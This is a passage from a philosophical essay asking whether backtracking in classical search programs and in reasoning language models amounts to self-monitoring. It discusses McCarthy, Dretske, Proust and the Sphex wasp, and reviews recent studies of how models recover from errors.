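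The animal may have learned only to press the third key for patterns that look a certain way. Researchers check this by switching to new kinds of stimulus that the animal has never associated with the key. If it still uses the key sensibly straight away, it must be responding to something more general than the look of the patterns.

Carruthers agrees that simple association does not explain the results, but he still doubts that the animals represent their own uncertainty. On his account, the decision to opt out could happen like this:

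1. The animal imagines pressing the "dense" key.
2. Drawing on its experience of the task, it appraises the action as unlikely to succeed.
3. The appraisal makes the animal feel bad about the action.
4. Pressing "dense" now seems a poor choice, so the animal opts out.

Every step concerns an action and its likely result, not the animal's own state of mind. Carruthers thinks that people may decide in the same way. Someone who says "I opted out because I felt uncertain" is describing their own mind, but they may have made the decision without any such description. He predicts that people who have difficulty representing mental states will still opt out sensibly, even if they judge their own uncertainty poorly. As far as he knew, nobody had tested this.

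Research on young children bears on the prediction. Paulus and colleagues, whose study Proust summarises, taught children aged three and a half to pair animals with objects, then tested their memory and had them rate their confidence on a row of smiley faces. The children reported no more confidence in the pairs they remembered than in those they didn't, but they looked longer at the confident faces when they had answered correctly. So children can have a signal of accuracy that they don't report. This finding supports Proust against anyone who thinks that monitoring requires self-description, but Carruthers can accept it too, because the signal might concern the task and not the child's memory.

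The psychologist Josef Perner has a simpler reading of the animal experiments, and Langland-Hassan takes it seriously. On this reading, the animal judges only that the question is difficult. That doesn't require self-awareness, just as judging a room to be hot doesn't, even though how hot a room seems depends on the person in it.

Depth-first search clearly fails the metarepresentation standard because none of its stored items is about another. Truth maintenance is harder to classify because the answer depends on the definition of metarepresentation. A justification describes how the program derived one statement from others, so it is about the program's own representations. That is enough on a plain definition, but a stricter one would require concepts such as belief and doubt, which a truth maintenance system lacks. Meeting the plain definition does not mean meeting Proust's standard, because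 justifications carry no signal of how reliable the deductions were.

Metarepresentation is the standard that a language model can most easily appear to meet. The model that miscounted the multiples of 3 and 5 wrote that it had counted the multiples of 15 twice, which is a statement about its own earlier work. Carruthers's point about human reports also applies here. A system can describe its own thinking accurately without the description affecting its decision, so the model's statement doesn't establish what triggered the revision.

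### Giving the search program credit

Some people will think that these standards are too strict, and that a program that finds its own dead ends should get credit for doing so. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", seems at first to support them. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he claims that even thermostats have beliefs.

McCarthy's thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and its goal is for the room to be OK. McCarthy thinks it legitimate to attribute a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Attributing a belief is useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. It can be useful even for a program whose complete code is available, because the program's current state may be hard to observe, simulating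 the program may take far too long, and the quickest way to find a fault may be to ask what false belief the program has.

The philosopher John Searle found McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs ridiculous. In a 1983 passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he calls it his favourite among the exaggerated claims made for computers. McCarthy had conceded that attributing beliefs to a thermostat brought only a modest benefit, and that he was partly trying to provoke. He also set conditions for a good attribution of beliefs, which rule out attributing any to a stone. The beliefs should be reasonably consistent, change sensibly with new information and help to explain what the machine does, and there should be no more of them than the explanation needs.

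Under this approach, depth-first search can have beliefs. Once it has tried everything on 5 and 7, one might describe it as believing that they can't make 13. But that is a belief about numbers, and McCarthy attributes beliefs about oneself much less readily. He writes that the thermostat "doesn't believe that it believes the room is too hot". In his own heating system, a stuck valve kept hot water flowing upstairs. The controller tried to shut off the flow and couldn't, but he sees no reason to say it knew that it couldn't. A more advanced system would know whether its actions had succeeded and would adapt when they failed. PLANEX meets part of that description, though it keeps no record of the actions that failed.

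In *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, McCarthy (1995) later set out what a robot would need to observe about itself. The requirements include keeping a journal of its physical and intellectual activity, observing its own intentions, and observing whether it knows a particular telephone number. A depth-first search program has no comparable way to report that it doesn't know the answer. When it runs out of options, it reports that the puzzle has no solution.

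McCarthy (1997) gives the clearest reason not to credit the program with self-monitoring, in *Todd Moody's Zombies*. He writes that a robot should observe its own goals, and that a stack of subgoals does not achieve this unless the stack is "observable and not merely obeyable". Depth-first search obeys its stack, but the program has no instructions for examining the stack and drawing conclusions from it. A programmer can print the stack to learn about the search, but that makes it observable only to the programmer.

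McCarthy applies the same test to truth maintenance, which he calls "reason maintenance". These systems record where beliefs came from, but he says the records are not sentences the system can use in reasoning, and no part of the system observes them and forms sentences about them. The test seems too strict as a condition for control, since the records affect which beliefs the system withdraws. It is more reasonable as a condition for self-awareness, which is what McCarthy was discussing.

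So the most famous advocate of mental descriptions for simple machines gives little support to the claim that depth-first search monitors itself. Someone could still defend that claim by adopting the loosest version of the control standard, but then almost everything would count as self-monitoring. Langland-Hassan makes a similar point about relaxing the metarepresentation standard. If any state that represents another counts, with or without concepts, then swatting a fly and skipping rope become metacognitive, because the brain predicts and checks its own movements. The encyclopedia's entry gives keeping one's balance as another example.

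This does not refute the generous view, since a trivial claim can still be true. But McCarthy himself thought that an attribution has to distinguish a machine's present state from its other possible states, or from the states of other machines. If every feedback loop monitors itself, then knowing that a reasoning model does so doesn't help us tell which of its revisions came from tracking its own work and which came from habit.

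### The objection that it is just mechanism

The opposite response is to deny the program any credit on the ground that its retreat is "just mechanism". The program compares two numbers, removes an entry from a list and follows its next instruction. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an online essay about a robot that shoots at blue objects, similarly argues that the robot merely executes behaviour and that the goal belonged to the people who had it built.

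A standard that disqualifies any system whose error detection has a mechanism would also disqualify people. When someone feels that an answer is wrong, neurons are responding to other neurons. Proust cites a proposal that a simple threshold underlies some feelings of this kind. In that proposal, the brain registers how easily it has processed something and produces a positive or negative feeling depending on whether the ease passes a certain level. A programmer could write that in a few lines. The essay later introduces behaviourism as an early theory that treated people as executors of behaviour, so it does not offer a way to exclude only machines.

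This reply removes one reason for denying that a program monitors itself, but it gives no reason for thinking that the program does. The better reason for denying that depth-first search monitors itself is that its code contains nothing that tracks how well the search is going, not that it runs on code. Dennett complained in *The practical requirements for making a conscious robot* that people had argued about conscious robots purely in terms of what was possible in principle. The mechanism objection has the same fault, since people can make it without looking at how any particular system works.

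Even so, the objection points to a bias in how people judge machines. Mental descriptions of the puzzle program sound inflated because anyone can read its code and see exactly why it backtracks. The same descriptions sound more natural for a reasoning model, whose weights nobody can read that way. McCarthy thought that mental descriptions were most useful for systems whose structure is poorly understood. That may justify using them as a convenience, but not knowing how a model works is no evidence that it tracks anything the search program doesn't.

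### Control or self-awareness

Anyone judging a case of error recovery has to choose a standard before looking at the evidence. They also have to decide whether meeting the standard is supposed to show that the system controls its own work or that it is aware of itself.

For many practical purposes, only control matters. An engineer deciding whether a model can check its own arithmetic needs to know how often it catches mistakes and how often it discards correct work, not whether it is aware of doing so. A version of Proust's standard without the conscious feelings is suitable here, because the engineer wants the system to change course when it has gone wrong and continue when it hasn't.

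A claim of self-awareness needs an additional argument, and each available argument requires something different. Proust thinks that sensitivity to one's own uncertainty is a basic form of self-awareness, but her case depends on conscious feelings and on similarities between animal and human brains, neither of which can be assumed in a program. Langland-Hassan treats the ability to judge difficulty as one ingredient of self-knowledge. That ability leads to self-knowledge only in a thinker who can follow a rule such as "if the question is very difficult, believe that you do not know the answer", which requires the concept of knowing. McCarthy (1995), in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, equates consciousness of self with a program's having certain kinds of facts about its own mental processes.

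In 1979 McCarthy had been inclined to accept something much simpler as the most primitive form of self-consciousness. A system would only need a substantial set of conditions, such as the positions of its joints, that it can almost always observe or control. A robot arm could be self-aware in this sense without monitoring any reasoning. A system might also monitor its thinking well enough to satisfy an engineer and still lack the concepts that Langland-Hassan requires. Evidence that a model catches its own mistakes directly supports a claim about control, but it supports a claim about self-awareness only if one of these further arguments is sound.

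## Checking for flexibility

"Flexible" can mean several things, and some classical programs are flexible in one or two of these senses. Reasoning models are also less flexible than their prose makes them seem. Both points weaken the reply to the argument from depth-first search that the program retreats rigidly, whereas a reasoning model revises its work flexibly.

### Four kinds of flexibility

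A system could recover from failure flexibly in any of these ways:

- Breadth: it works on many kinds of problem.
- Variety of triggers: many kinds of trouble can make it change course.
- Choice of return point: it can go back to whichever earlier step caused the failure, not just to the latest one.
- Change of method: it can switch to a different approach instead of trying the next option within the same one.

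The procedure for making 13 works on only one sort of puzzle, though a programmer can adapt depth-first search to sudoku or mazes by rewriting the choices and tests. A clause-learning solver can solve different problems without being rewritten, once someone translates them into clauses. Sudoku can be translated using 729 variables, one for each digit in each cell. A reasoning model accepts a wider range of problems than either, including puzzles in ordinary English and questions that are hard to turn into clauses.

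Reasoning models also revise their work for more kinds of reasons than classical solvers do. A solver backtracks only when a clause fails, but a reasoning model may revise its work after finding a contradiction, getting an implausibly large answer or rereading the question.

The solver does best at choosing where to return, because it can jump past irrelevant choices. A reasoning model can return to any step it has written, but nothing ensures it picks the right one.

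Another way to solve the puzzle is to work backwards from 13 instead of trying combinations. If the last step adds 7, then 2 and 3 must make 6, which they do when multiplied. A reasoning model can switch to this method halfway through, but depth-first search and clause-learning solvers can't, although some solvers restart when a search takes too long. Shakey's software came a little closer to changing its method, because PLANEX called the planner when it could no longer use the existing plan, but the designers had arranged that switch in advance.

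| Kind of flexibility | Depth-first search | Clause-learning solver | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Only if a programmer rewrites the choices and tests | Wide, once someone has translated the problem into clauses | Very wide, with uneven success |
| Variety of triggers | A failed test, or nothing left to try | A clause with every option false | Many, though it can miss obvious ones |
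| Choice of return point | None: always the latest choice | Good: it calculates the return point from the conflict | Possible but unreliable |
| Change of method | None | Very little | Possible but unreliable |

So reasoning models are more flexible in their triggers, their methods, and the range of problems they accept, but a classical solver is better at returning to the right place.

### How well reasoning models recover

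A model that recovers from errors on many kinds of task may not recover equally well on all of them. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared reasoning models with "instruct" models, which lack the same training in reasoning at length. It measured how often each kind reached the right answer when its reasoning contained at least one detected failure. Reasoning models recovered two to three times as often on some tasks that reward step-by-step computation, but instruct models recovered more often on LogiQA2, which the paper classes as a pattern-matching task.

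Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested what models do when their reasoning has gone badly off course. They used five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and questions from five datasets covering mathematics, science and programming. They prepared four kinds of unhelpful thought:

- Uninformative: filler phrases with no content specific to the problem.
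- Irrelevant: reasoning about a completely different question, such as one on photosynthesis when the real question is about a polynomial.
- Misdirecting: reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question.
- Incorrect: reasoning about the right question that ends in a wrong answer.

In one test, the models read a question and a thought and judged whether the thought was helpful. In the other, Yang and colleagues inserted the thought at the start of each model's own reasoning, and the model could then follow that thought or take a different approach.

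The larger models identified irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly but recovered from them poorly. Every kind of inserted thought lowered accuracy, in the worst case by 92% of its original level. Size did not help when the irrelevant thoughts were cut to a tenth of their full length, and the smallest model was then 1.3 times as accurate as the largest.

Yang and colleagues read 30 successes and 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model on these short thoughts. In 16 of the successes, the model wrote that it was working on the wrong question and returned to the right one. In 28 of the failures, it carried on in the style of the irrelevant thought. Yet 29 of the failures contained at least one "aha moment", where the model stopped to re-evaluate its reasoning. It re-evaluated steps within the irrelevant line of thought, but never the line of thought itself.

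Prompting helped only partly. Instructing the models to find and correct mistakes changed accuracy by −0.05 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the inserted thought raised accuracy by 0.15 to 0.34 for incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts. Even then, the models reached at most about half the accuracy they had without an inserted thought.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models' self-re-evaluation is far from a general "meta-cognitive" awareness. The results support that conclusion for these models, but they don't rule out that the models track their own reasoning to some extent. The identification test specified what sort of unhelpfulness to look for, whereas the recovery test usually gave no such hint. The inserted thoughts also came from outside, and a model might handle its own mistakes differently. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in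 Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often give a correct final answer even after researchers insert an error into their reasoning.

A model may also detect an error but fail to recover because it lacks the skill to correct it. Theron found that instruct models solved fewer than 40% of problems even when they were told where the error was. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) altered models' own reasoning at fixed points, let them continue, and found that a change of style could impair recovery even when it introduced no error in meaning. Such sensitivity to style is a kind of flexibility, but it shouldn't be credited as self-monitoring.

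### Bursts of revision

*The Shape of Overthinking* examines when revisions occur and whether they cluster. It uses 6,000 traces, made up of 100 attempts at each of 60 problems. Half the problems come from the 2024 competition and half from 2025. Qwen3-8B produced the traces and then, with its long reasoning switched off, scored each line for how strongly it reversed earlier work. The researchers grouped the reversals above a chosen score into bursts, in which each reversal began within 500 words of the one before.

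Using moderate thresholds, the researchers found that correct traces for the 2024 problems contained about 1.8 bursts of two or more reversals on average, and incorrect traces about 4.7. For the 2025 problems, the figures were about 2.2 and 4.5. Incorrect traces are usually longer, which gives them more room for bursts, so the researchers also compared traces at the same fraction of their length. In the last twentieth of the 2024 traces, 4% to 5% of lines in correct traces were reversals, compared with 21% to 25% in incorrect ones.

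Correct traces usually had their first reversal earlier than incorrect ones, after about 2,000 words instead of 3,000 for the 2024 problems. So a single early revision is compatible with success, though repeated late revisions are a bad sign. The comparison doesn't show whether late revisions cause the failures, because hard problems could produce both and the averages mix hard problems with easy ones. Labels from the same base model may also share its blind spots.

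In one trace, a model chose its return point well. The task was to find the smallest number *n* for which *n*⁴ + 1 is divisible by 17². The model wrote *n* as 2 + 17*t*, expanded the expression and reached an equation with no solution. It then noted that a theorem guarantees a solution, and concluded that its mistake "must be in expanding". It was right, because the equation contained −16 where correct working gives −17. This goes beyond what a clause-learning solver does, since such a solver treats every step it carried out as correct.

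The trace still ended with the wrong answer, 134. That number meets the condition, but so does 110. A program that tried 1, 2, 3 and so on would have found 110 first.

### Wandering and exhaustive search

Depth-first search always leaves a dead end if the problem is finite. In the puzzle, each call has a limited number of options and tries each one at most once. Each operation also leaves one fewer number, so no line of choices can go on forever. Every call therefore either succeeds or runs out of options and returns false, though this may take a very long time on a large problem. In a maze, where steps can lead in a circle, the program also needs a record of the places it has visited. With that record, rigid bookkeeping is enough to guarantee that it never gets stuck.

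Reasoning models have no such guarantee. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, argue that the models wander through the possible solutions instead of searching them systematically. They illustrate the cost with a search in which every decision has two branches. Suppose that a model has a probability *q* of considering both branches at each decision, that solutions lie *d* decisions deep, and that there are *m* of them. They give the probability of finding at least one solution as

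p = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

If *q* is 0.95 and there are five solutions, the model succeeds about 99% of the time at a depth of 10, but only about 35% of the time at a depth of 50. The formula is idealised because it treats the routes to different solutions as independent, but it shows how a model could look thorough on small problems and fail on larger ones.

Lu and colleagues tested six models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3, by asking them to list every distinct ordering of a list with repeated items. All six eventually missed more orderings as the number of possibilities grew. The researchers also describe models returning to the wrong earlier state or repeating something they had already tried. In a puzzle like the one about making 13, but with four numbers and a target of 24, one model repeated the same loop 90 times and used up its allowance of text. Sonnet 3.7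 tried many combinations but listed only a small subset when asked to summarise them.

Lu and colleagues suggest that these failures occur because a model writes one continuous sequence of text and has no stack to keep its place in the search. A few lines of ordinary code therefore keep a more reliable record of what remains to try than the model does. However, the study required the models to write their reasoning in a fixed format, which may have hindered them, and newer models may search more thoroughly.

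Models may also vary their methods less than they could. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that repeated attempts by the same model often follow very similar reasoning, even when many valid approaches exist. A model that can change methods in principle may not do so when its current method fails.

### Does flexibility make something reasoning?

Philosophers disagree about what it would show if a future model were flexible in all four ways. Their dispute is about reasoning, but the arguments also apply to self-monitoring.

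Hilary Kornblith holds in a 2012 book that animals can reason without reflecting on their own thoughts. Boghossian's *Reasoning and Reflection* (2016) quotes Kornblith's main contrast, which is between a frog and a piping plover. A frog flicks its tongue at a metal pellet as if it were a fly, and does so again each time another pellet rolls past. A piping plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure intruders away from its nest. If the same person walks past every day without disturbing the nest, the plover stops pretending for that person but still does so for a stranger. Kornblith says the plover combines new information with stored information, and that this is reasoning rather than a mere response to a stimulus.

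Depth-first search is like the frog, since it tested 7 twice in a row on the puzzle. A clause-learning solver is more like the plover, because it reuses learned clauses in new circumstances. If flexible use of information is enough for reasoning, there is a good case that the solver is reasoning too.

Boghossian rejects Kornblith's conclusion even for the plover. The frog's behaviour follows a rule with one condition, and the plover's follows a rule with an exception added. Boghossian argues that a slightly more complicated built-in rule can't turn a mechanism into reasoning. A burglar alarm also moves from one informational state to another because of what those states represent, but nobody thinks it reasons.

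Shea makes a more precise objection in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*. When people reason, it often seems to them that the conclusion follows from the premises. Someone can follow every line of a mathematical proof and still lack that sense at one step. Shea points out that flexibility can't explain this difference, because it gives us only "more and less sophisticated patterns of transitions between contents". He thinks the missing element is a feeling of reliability, though he doesn't claim to have refuted Kornblith outright.

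Shea's objection applies even more directly to self-monitoring. A programmer could keep adding triggers and methods to a solver, each responding to some feature of the problem. The solver would become more sophisticated, but none of these additions would make it track its own processing.

Kornblith can accept this. Smithies, in *Reflection On*, summarises Kornblith's examples as a case for cognition without metacognition. Besides the plover, they include chimpanzees that fish for termites and three-year-olds who can talk but fail false-belief tests. Smithies agrees that these animals and children can respond to reasons without any capacity for reflection. The examples wouldn't support that case if flexible behaviour were itself a sign of reflection. They leave open whether a plover has some simpler form of self-monitoring, such as a signal of confidence, but its flexibility doesn't show that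 it does.

### The digger wasp

Rigid behaviour makes people reluctant to credit an animal or a program with anything like thought. The best-known example is a story about a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to its burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside as if to inspect, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while the wasp is inside, the wasp brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the story, the wasp repeated this forty times in a row.

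*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces how the anecdote spread. Dean Wooldridge told it in a 1963 book on the brain and compared the wasp's behaviour to subroutines stored in a computer. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that only looks intelligent. Daniel Dennett used the story to raise the worry that people might be sphexish too, only less obviously.

The wasps' behaviour varies much more than this story suggests. Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879, also found a colony where the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few trials. In a 1985 study, Jane Brockmann moved the prey up to 15 times for each of 31 wasps. Twelve went back into the burrow every time, ten broke the pattern, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. The repeated visits may also serve a purpose, since Walter Teschner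 noted that some wasps go inside to turn round.

The story is persuasive because a visit to the burrow looks like a sensible check at first, but seems like a step in a fixed sequence once the wasp has made it forty times. This repetition is a fair reason to doubt that the wasp is reasoning about the state of its burrow. It doesn't prove that the wasp isn't monitoring itself, because an animal could register that something had gone wrong and have no other response available. A wasp that breaks the pattern after five trials need not be monitoring itself either, since a simple tendency to respond less to a repeated event would have the same result.

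The model that repeated its loop 90 times was more sphexish, by the story's standard, than the puzzle program, which would have finished. Yet few people would conclude that the puzzle program monitors itself more than the model does. Keijzer suggests that the story appeals to us partly because people automatically sort what they see into agents and non-agents. If so, we may be reluctant to credit a rigid program with self-monitoring as much because of that habit as because of anything we know about how the program works.

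### Intelligence or self-monitoring

Flexibility and self-monitoring can occur separately. A program could solve a thousand kinds of problem by a thousand methods, choosing each method based on features of the problem, without keeping any information about how well it was doing. Another program could solve only the puzzle about 13, always in the same order, but count how often its divisions had turned out wrong and recheck a division whenever the count rose too high. The second program would be rigid in all four ways but still have a simple kind of self-monitoring.

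Flexibility does indicate intelligence, in the sense of being able to solve varied problems well. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed the moves that models considered while playing a game, and found that models that searched more tended to win more. The same was true of a single model, GPT-OSS-120B, when the researchers raised its reasoning effort. But an ordinary chess program also plays better when it searches further. The result is evidence of the models' skill, and would be the same if nothing in them tracked the quality of their search.

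Some of the four kinds of flexibility are better evidence of self-monitoring than others, though. Breadth is almost no evidence of it. A choice of return point or a change of method is stronger evidence if it depends on how the system's own work has gone. The model in the competition trace attributed the failure to its expansion instead of concluding that the problem had no solution, so it treated its own working as something that could be wrong. That is better evidence than a switch from one method to another would be, although imitation could still explain the sentence.

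## Checking whether the trigger was learned

A programmer wrote the test that makes the sudoku program erase a digit, but nobody wrote a rule for when a reasoning model should write "wait". Wu and Xiao relied on this kind of difference when they attributed self-monitoring to their trained agents but not to a thermostat. The philosopher Fred Dretske gives the best-developed argument that learning matters.

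### Dretske's argument

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske tries to show how a thought can cause behaviour because of what the thought is about. His answer depends on how the thought came to have its effect. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out three conditions that an output must meet to count as an action on this account:

1. An internal state of the system correlates with some feature of the environment.
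2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state correlates with the feature.

Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when the bird sees red pellets. If the bird pecks at them and they taste good, a connection forms between that state and pecking. The state then causes pecking because it accompanied red pellets in the bird's own past.

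The bend in a thermostat's metal strip also correlates with a condition, the temperature of the room. But the strip switches on the heating because an engineer knew that it bends as the room cools and connected it to the heating. Likewise, the program that looks for a way to make 13 gives up on 5 and 7 when a call returns "false" because a programmer understood what "false" would mean there.

A reasoning model might be more like the bird. Suppose it often enters a certain internal state after a wrong step, and revising in that state has tended to lead to correct answers. Training would then strengthen the link between the state and revising. The model would revise because the state had indicated errors during its training, not because a programmer had specified in advance when to revise.

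This is the best case for saying that learning matters, but Dretske's theory is about action, and the bird's state tracks pellets, not the bird. Self-monitoring needs a trigger that is about the system itself, and learning might make a trigger belong to the system without meeting that requirement.

### Objections to requiring learning

A learned trigger is not enough for self-monitoring, as Butlin's example of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, shows. During training, AlexNet's connections were adjusted after each answer using the correct label. Training linked a pattern of activity to the answer "panda" because that pattern had come to occur with pictures of pandas. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions although it pursues no goal, and Butlin concludes that the conditions are too weak for agency. They are also too weak for self-monitoring, because the panda pattern carries no information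 about how well AlexNet is working.

Learning does not seem necessary for self-monitoring either. If someone typed random numbers into a computer and they happened to match the weights of a trained reasoning model, the two models would pass through the same internal states, revise at the same points and make the same mistakes. It would be strange to say that only one of them monitored itself. Philosophers discuss a similar case called swampman, a perfect replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp. Butlin accepts that swampman would not be an agent at first. That is defensible if agents need goals and goals come from a history of learning or selection. It is harder to accept that self-monitoring needs such a history, because self-monitoring concerns what a system tracks now and what it does with the result.

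Dretske's defenders can reasonably reply that an internal state usually correlates with several things at once. The state that precedes "wait" might correlate with wrong steps, long calculations and unusually large numbers. The state's history might settle which of these it is supposed to indicate even if the present facts don't, because training strengthened the link between the state and "wait" because of one correlation and not the others. So even if learning is not required, it is useful to ask what a system's retreats correlated with during training.

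Butlin also reports Dennett's 1991 objection that design or evolution could connect a state to an output just as well as learning could. One answer is that, without a learning requirement, thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying and suggests that agents may need some independence from what their designers knew. An account of self-monitoring does not need a learning condition to exclude the thermostat, because a thermostat tracks the room's temperature and not its own processing.

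Some classical programs would still meet a learning condition. A clause-learning solver derives a new clause from a conflict, and that clause can make it backtrack sooner the next time. The solver is no different from a model in having a learning procedure written by programmers, since programmers also wrote the procedure that adjusts a model's weights.

### The same retreats, coded and learned

To find out what learning adds, we could compare two systems that backtrack at the same points, one because it was programmed to and the other because it was trained to. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) comes close to providing such a pair. Its task, ChainSearch, is a harder version of the puzzle about making 13. The rules are the same, except that the player gets six numbers and a target between 100 and 999, and need not use every number. A written solution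 shows each operation and the numbers available after it, and the word BACK marks a return to an earlier set of numbers.

A hand-written program produced the solutions used for training. It used a modified form of A*, a search method that gives each partial solution a score and continues from the one with the lowest. The score is

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of operations so far and h(n) is an estimate of how much work remains. The estimate uses rules of thumb from human players, such as getting close to the target with a big multiplication and adjusting afterwards. When the program leaves one branch for another, the trace shows BACK.

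Nwadike and colleagues then trained a model with 3 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model. They trained it first on about 6.9 million random explorations with legal moves, then on about 808,000 of the program's solutions. Its only training task was to predict the next piece of text. Given a new puzzle, the model writes a whole solution itself, including the retreats.

It is tempting to assume that BACK marks a dead end, but it often doesn't. One of the program's traces starts from 1, 2, 6, 8, 25 and 50, with a target of 202:

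1. It multiplies 8 by 25 to get 200, then goes back.
2. It multiplies 6 by 25 to get 150, then goes back.
3. It multiplies 6 by 50 to get 300, then goes back.
4. It multiplies 8 by 25 again, then adds 2 to get 202.

The first retreat abandoned a position one step from the solution. Even the paper's main example of a dead end is mistaken. Given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, the program multiplies 6 by 75 to get 450, then backtracks. Nwadike and colleagues say 425 can't be reached from there, but 10 ÷ 10 = 1, 3 − 1 = 2, 50 ÷ 2 = 25 and 450 − 25 = 425.

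In the training text, BACK accompanied positions that the A* program left for another branch. The program made no miscalculations, so BACK never accompanied one. If a state's history determines what it indicates, then whatever state makes the trained model write BACK indicates a position that A* would leave, not a mistake by the model.

| | The A* program | The trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Why it goes back | Another partial solution has a better score | BACK is a likely continuation of the text so far |
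| Record of other branches | A list of partial solutions with their scores | The text it has written; nobody has shown that it stores anything like the list |
| Operations | All legal | 96% legal |
| Numbers after each operation | Always correct | 95% correct |
| Final answer | Correct in every training trace | Correct for 71% of test puzzles |

### Whether the trained model can tell that it is failing

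Unlike the program, the trained model makes mistakes of its own, which it could track. Nwadike and colleagues looked for signs that it does, using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property off a model's internal activations (the values it computes as it runs). One set of probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct, and another predicted whether the target was still reachable from the current numbers.

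They measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is how often the probe gives a higher score to a trace that ends correctly than to one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. When predicting whether the final answer would be correct, the probes were above chance early in a trace and reached about 0.94 by the end.

The model's activations contain a lot of information about whether it will succeed. The figure of 0.94 is less impressive than it sounds, because by the end of a trace the model has written out its answer, which anyone could check by reading the text. The early predictions are more interesting, but they might partly reflect the puzzle's difficulty. A probe could do fairly well by detecting hard puzzles, even if the activations contained no information about the model's own work.

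Self-monitoring also requires the model to use this information. Nwadike and colleagues looked for an effect by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations to see whether its behaviour changes. They built the vectors in three ways:

- from the weights of a probe
- from the difference between the average activations in correct and incorrect traces
- by searching directly for a vector that made correct final answers more likely

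None of the methods helped consistently. In the main comparison, which used 256 test puzzles, the second and third methods each improved five answers, the most of any method, but the second made four others worse and the third made three worse. Steering with probe weights across all 22 available attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text, improved three answers and worsened seven. Applying the vectors more frequently changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

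These results count against the idea that a single "on the right track" signal guides the model's reasoning. But they don't show that the model's information about success goes unused. Shifting a signal of success might leave the model's arithmetic as bad as before, even if that signal affects when the model goes back. A better test of self-monitoring would shift the signal towards failure and check whether the model goes back more often. Nwadike and colleagues did count changes in the use of BACK, but the effects varied with the method and place of intervention, with no common pattern of better reasoning.

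### Learning from mistakes as well as dead ends

Training can also link backtracking to mistakes. In *Step Back to Leap Forward*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on a similar puzzle with four numbers and targets up to 100. Half of the training examples were correct solutions. The others contained the start of a correct solution, then a wrong step, then a special marker meaning "backtrack". Some wrong steps were poor choices, but others were miscalculations or broke the rules. In one example, the goal is to make 62 from 2, 10, 39 and 45. After 45 − 39 = 6, the next step adds 39 to 6, which uses 39 twice, and the marker follows.

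The researchers left the wrong steps out of what the model had to predict, so it learned to flag them without learning to make them. They call the method self-backtracking, but the model learned only when to backtrack, and a hand-written procedure does the backtracking. The procedure samples several continuations from the model and sets aside the flagged ones. It can then return some of those to the previous position and have the model continue from there. Finally, it picks the solution to which the model assigns the highest probability.

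Most of the improvement came without backtracking. The smaller model solved 29% of puzzles with new targets when it had trained only on correct solutions and wrote a single answer. With the flags and 32 samples, it solved 72% without backtracking. Allowing one round of backtracking raised this to 74%. Yang, Zhu and colleagues infer that the flag works as an evaluation of the current position, in place of a separate model trained to score answers.

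This is a stronger candidate for self-monitoring than ChainSearch, because the flag accompanied miscalculations during training and now affects which answer the system gives. But the researchers, not the model, produced the mistakes in the training data. The model learned to recognize certain steps on the page as wrong, as someone could by marking other people's homework. It might apply that skill to its own steps without distinguishing them from anyone else's. A programmer could also reproduce much of the trigger with code that repeats each calculation and checks that no number appears twice.

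The model learned from the results of its searches, which a coded checker would not do. The researchers collected the correct solutions that the full procedure found, trained the model on them, and repeated this three times. The model then solved about 80% of puzzles in a single attempt, using 34 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average. The full procedure had used the equivalent of 355 tokens to solve 73%. Training had made most of the searching unnecessary, whereas a depth-first program would search just as long on its thousandth puzzle as on its first. But backtracking less because it has become more skilful does not make a system better at monitoring itself.

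### Copying depth-first search

In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 17 million parameters on written traces of depth-first searches, using 500,000 arithmetic puzzles of the same general kind. They trained a second model of the same size on correct solutions only. They then tested both models on 200 new puzzles with equal amounts of computation. The first model ran one long search with retreats, while the second made many separate attempts, of which the researchers counted the best.

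The model that never retreated did better at every level of computation. Qin and colleagues found two reasons for this. The copied traces committed the model that retreated to a prescribed order of search, in which it reached more wrong final numbers before the right one. Writing out every step also used up computation. On sudoku, where a solution takes many dependent steps, the model that retreated did better.

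The first model had therefore copied the program's rigid search as well as its backtracking. Training on a mixture of search orders helped, as did leaving out some of the written steps, but neither closed the gap on the arithmetic puzzles. If learning a trigger were an advantage in itself, we would expect to see that advantage here.

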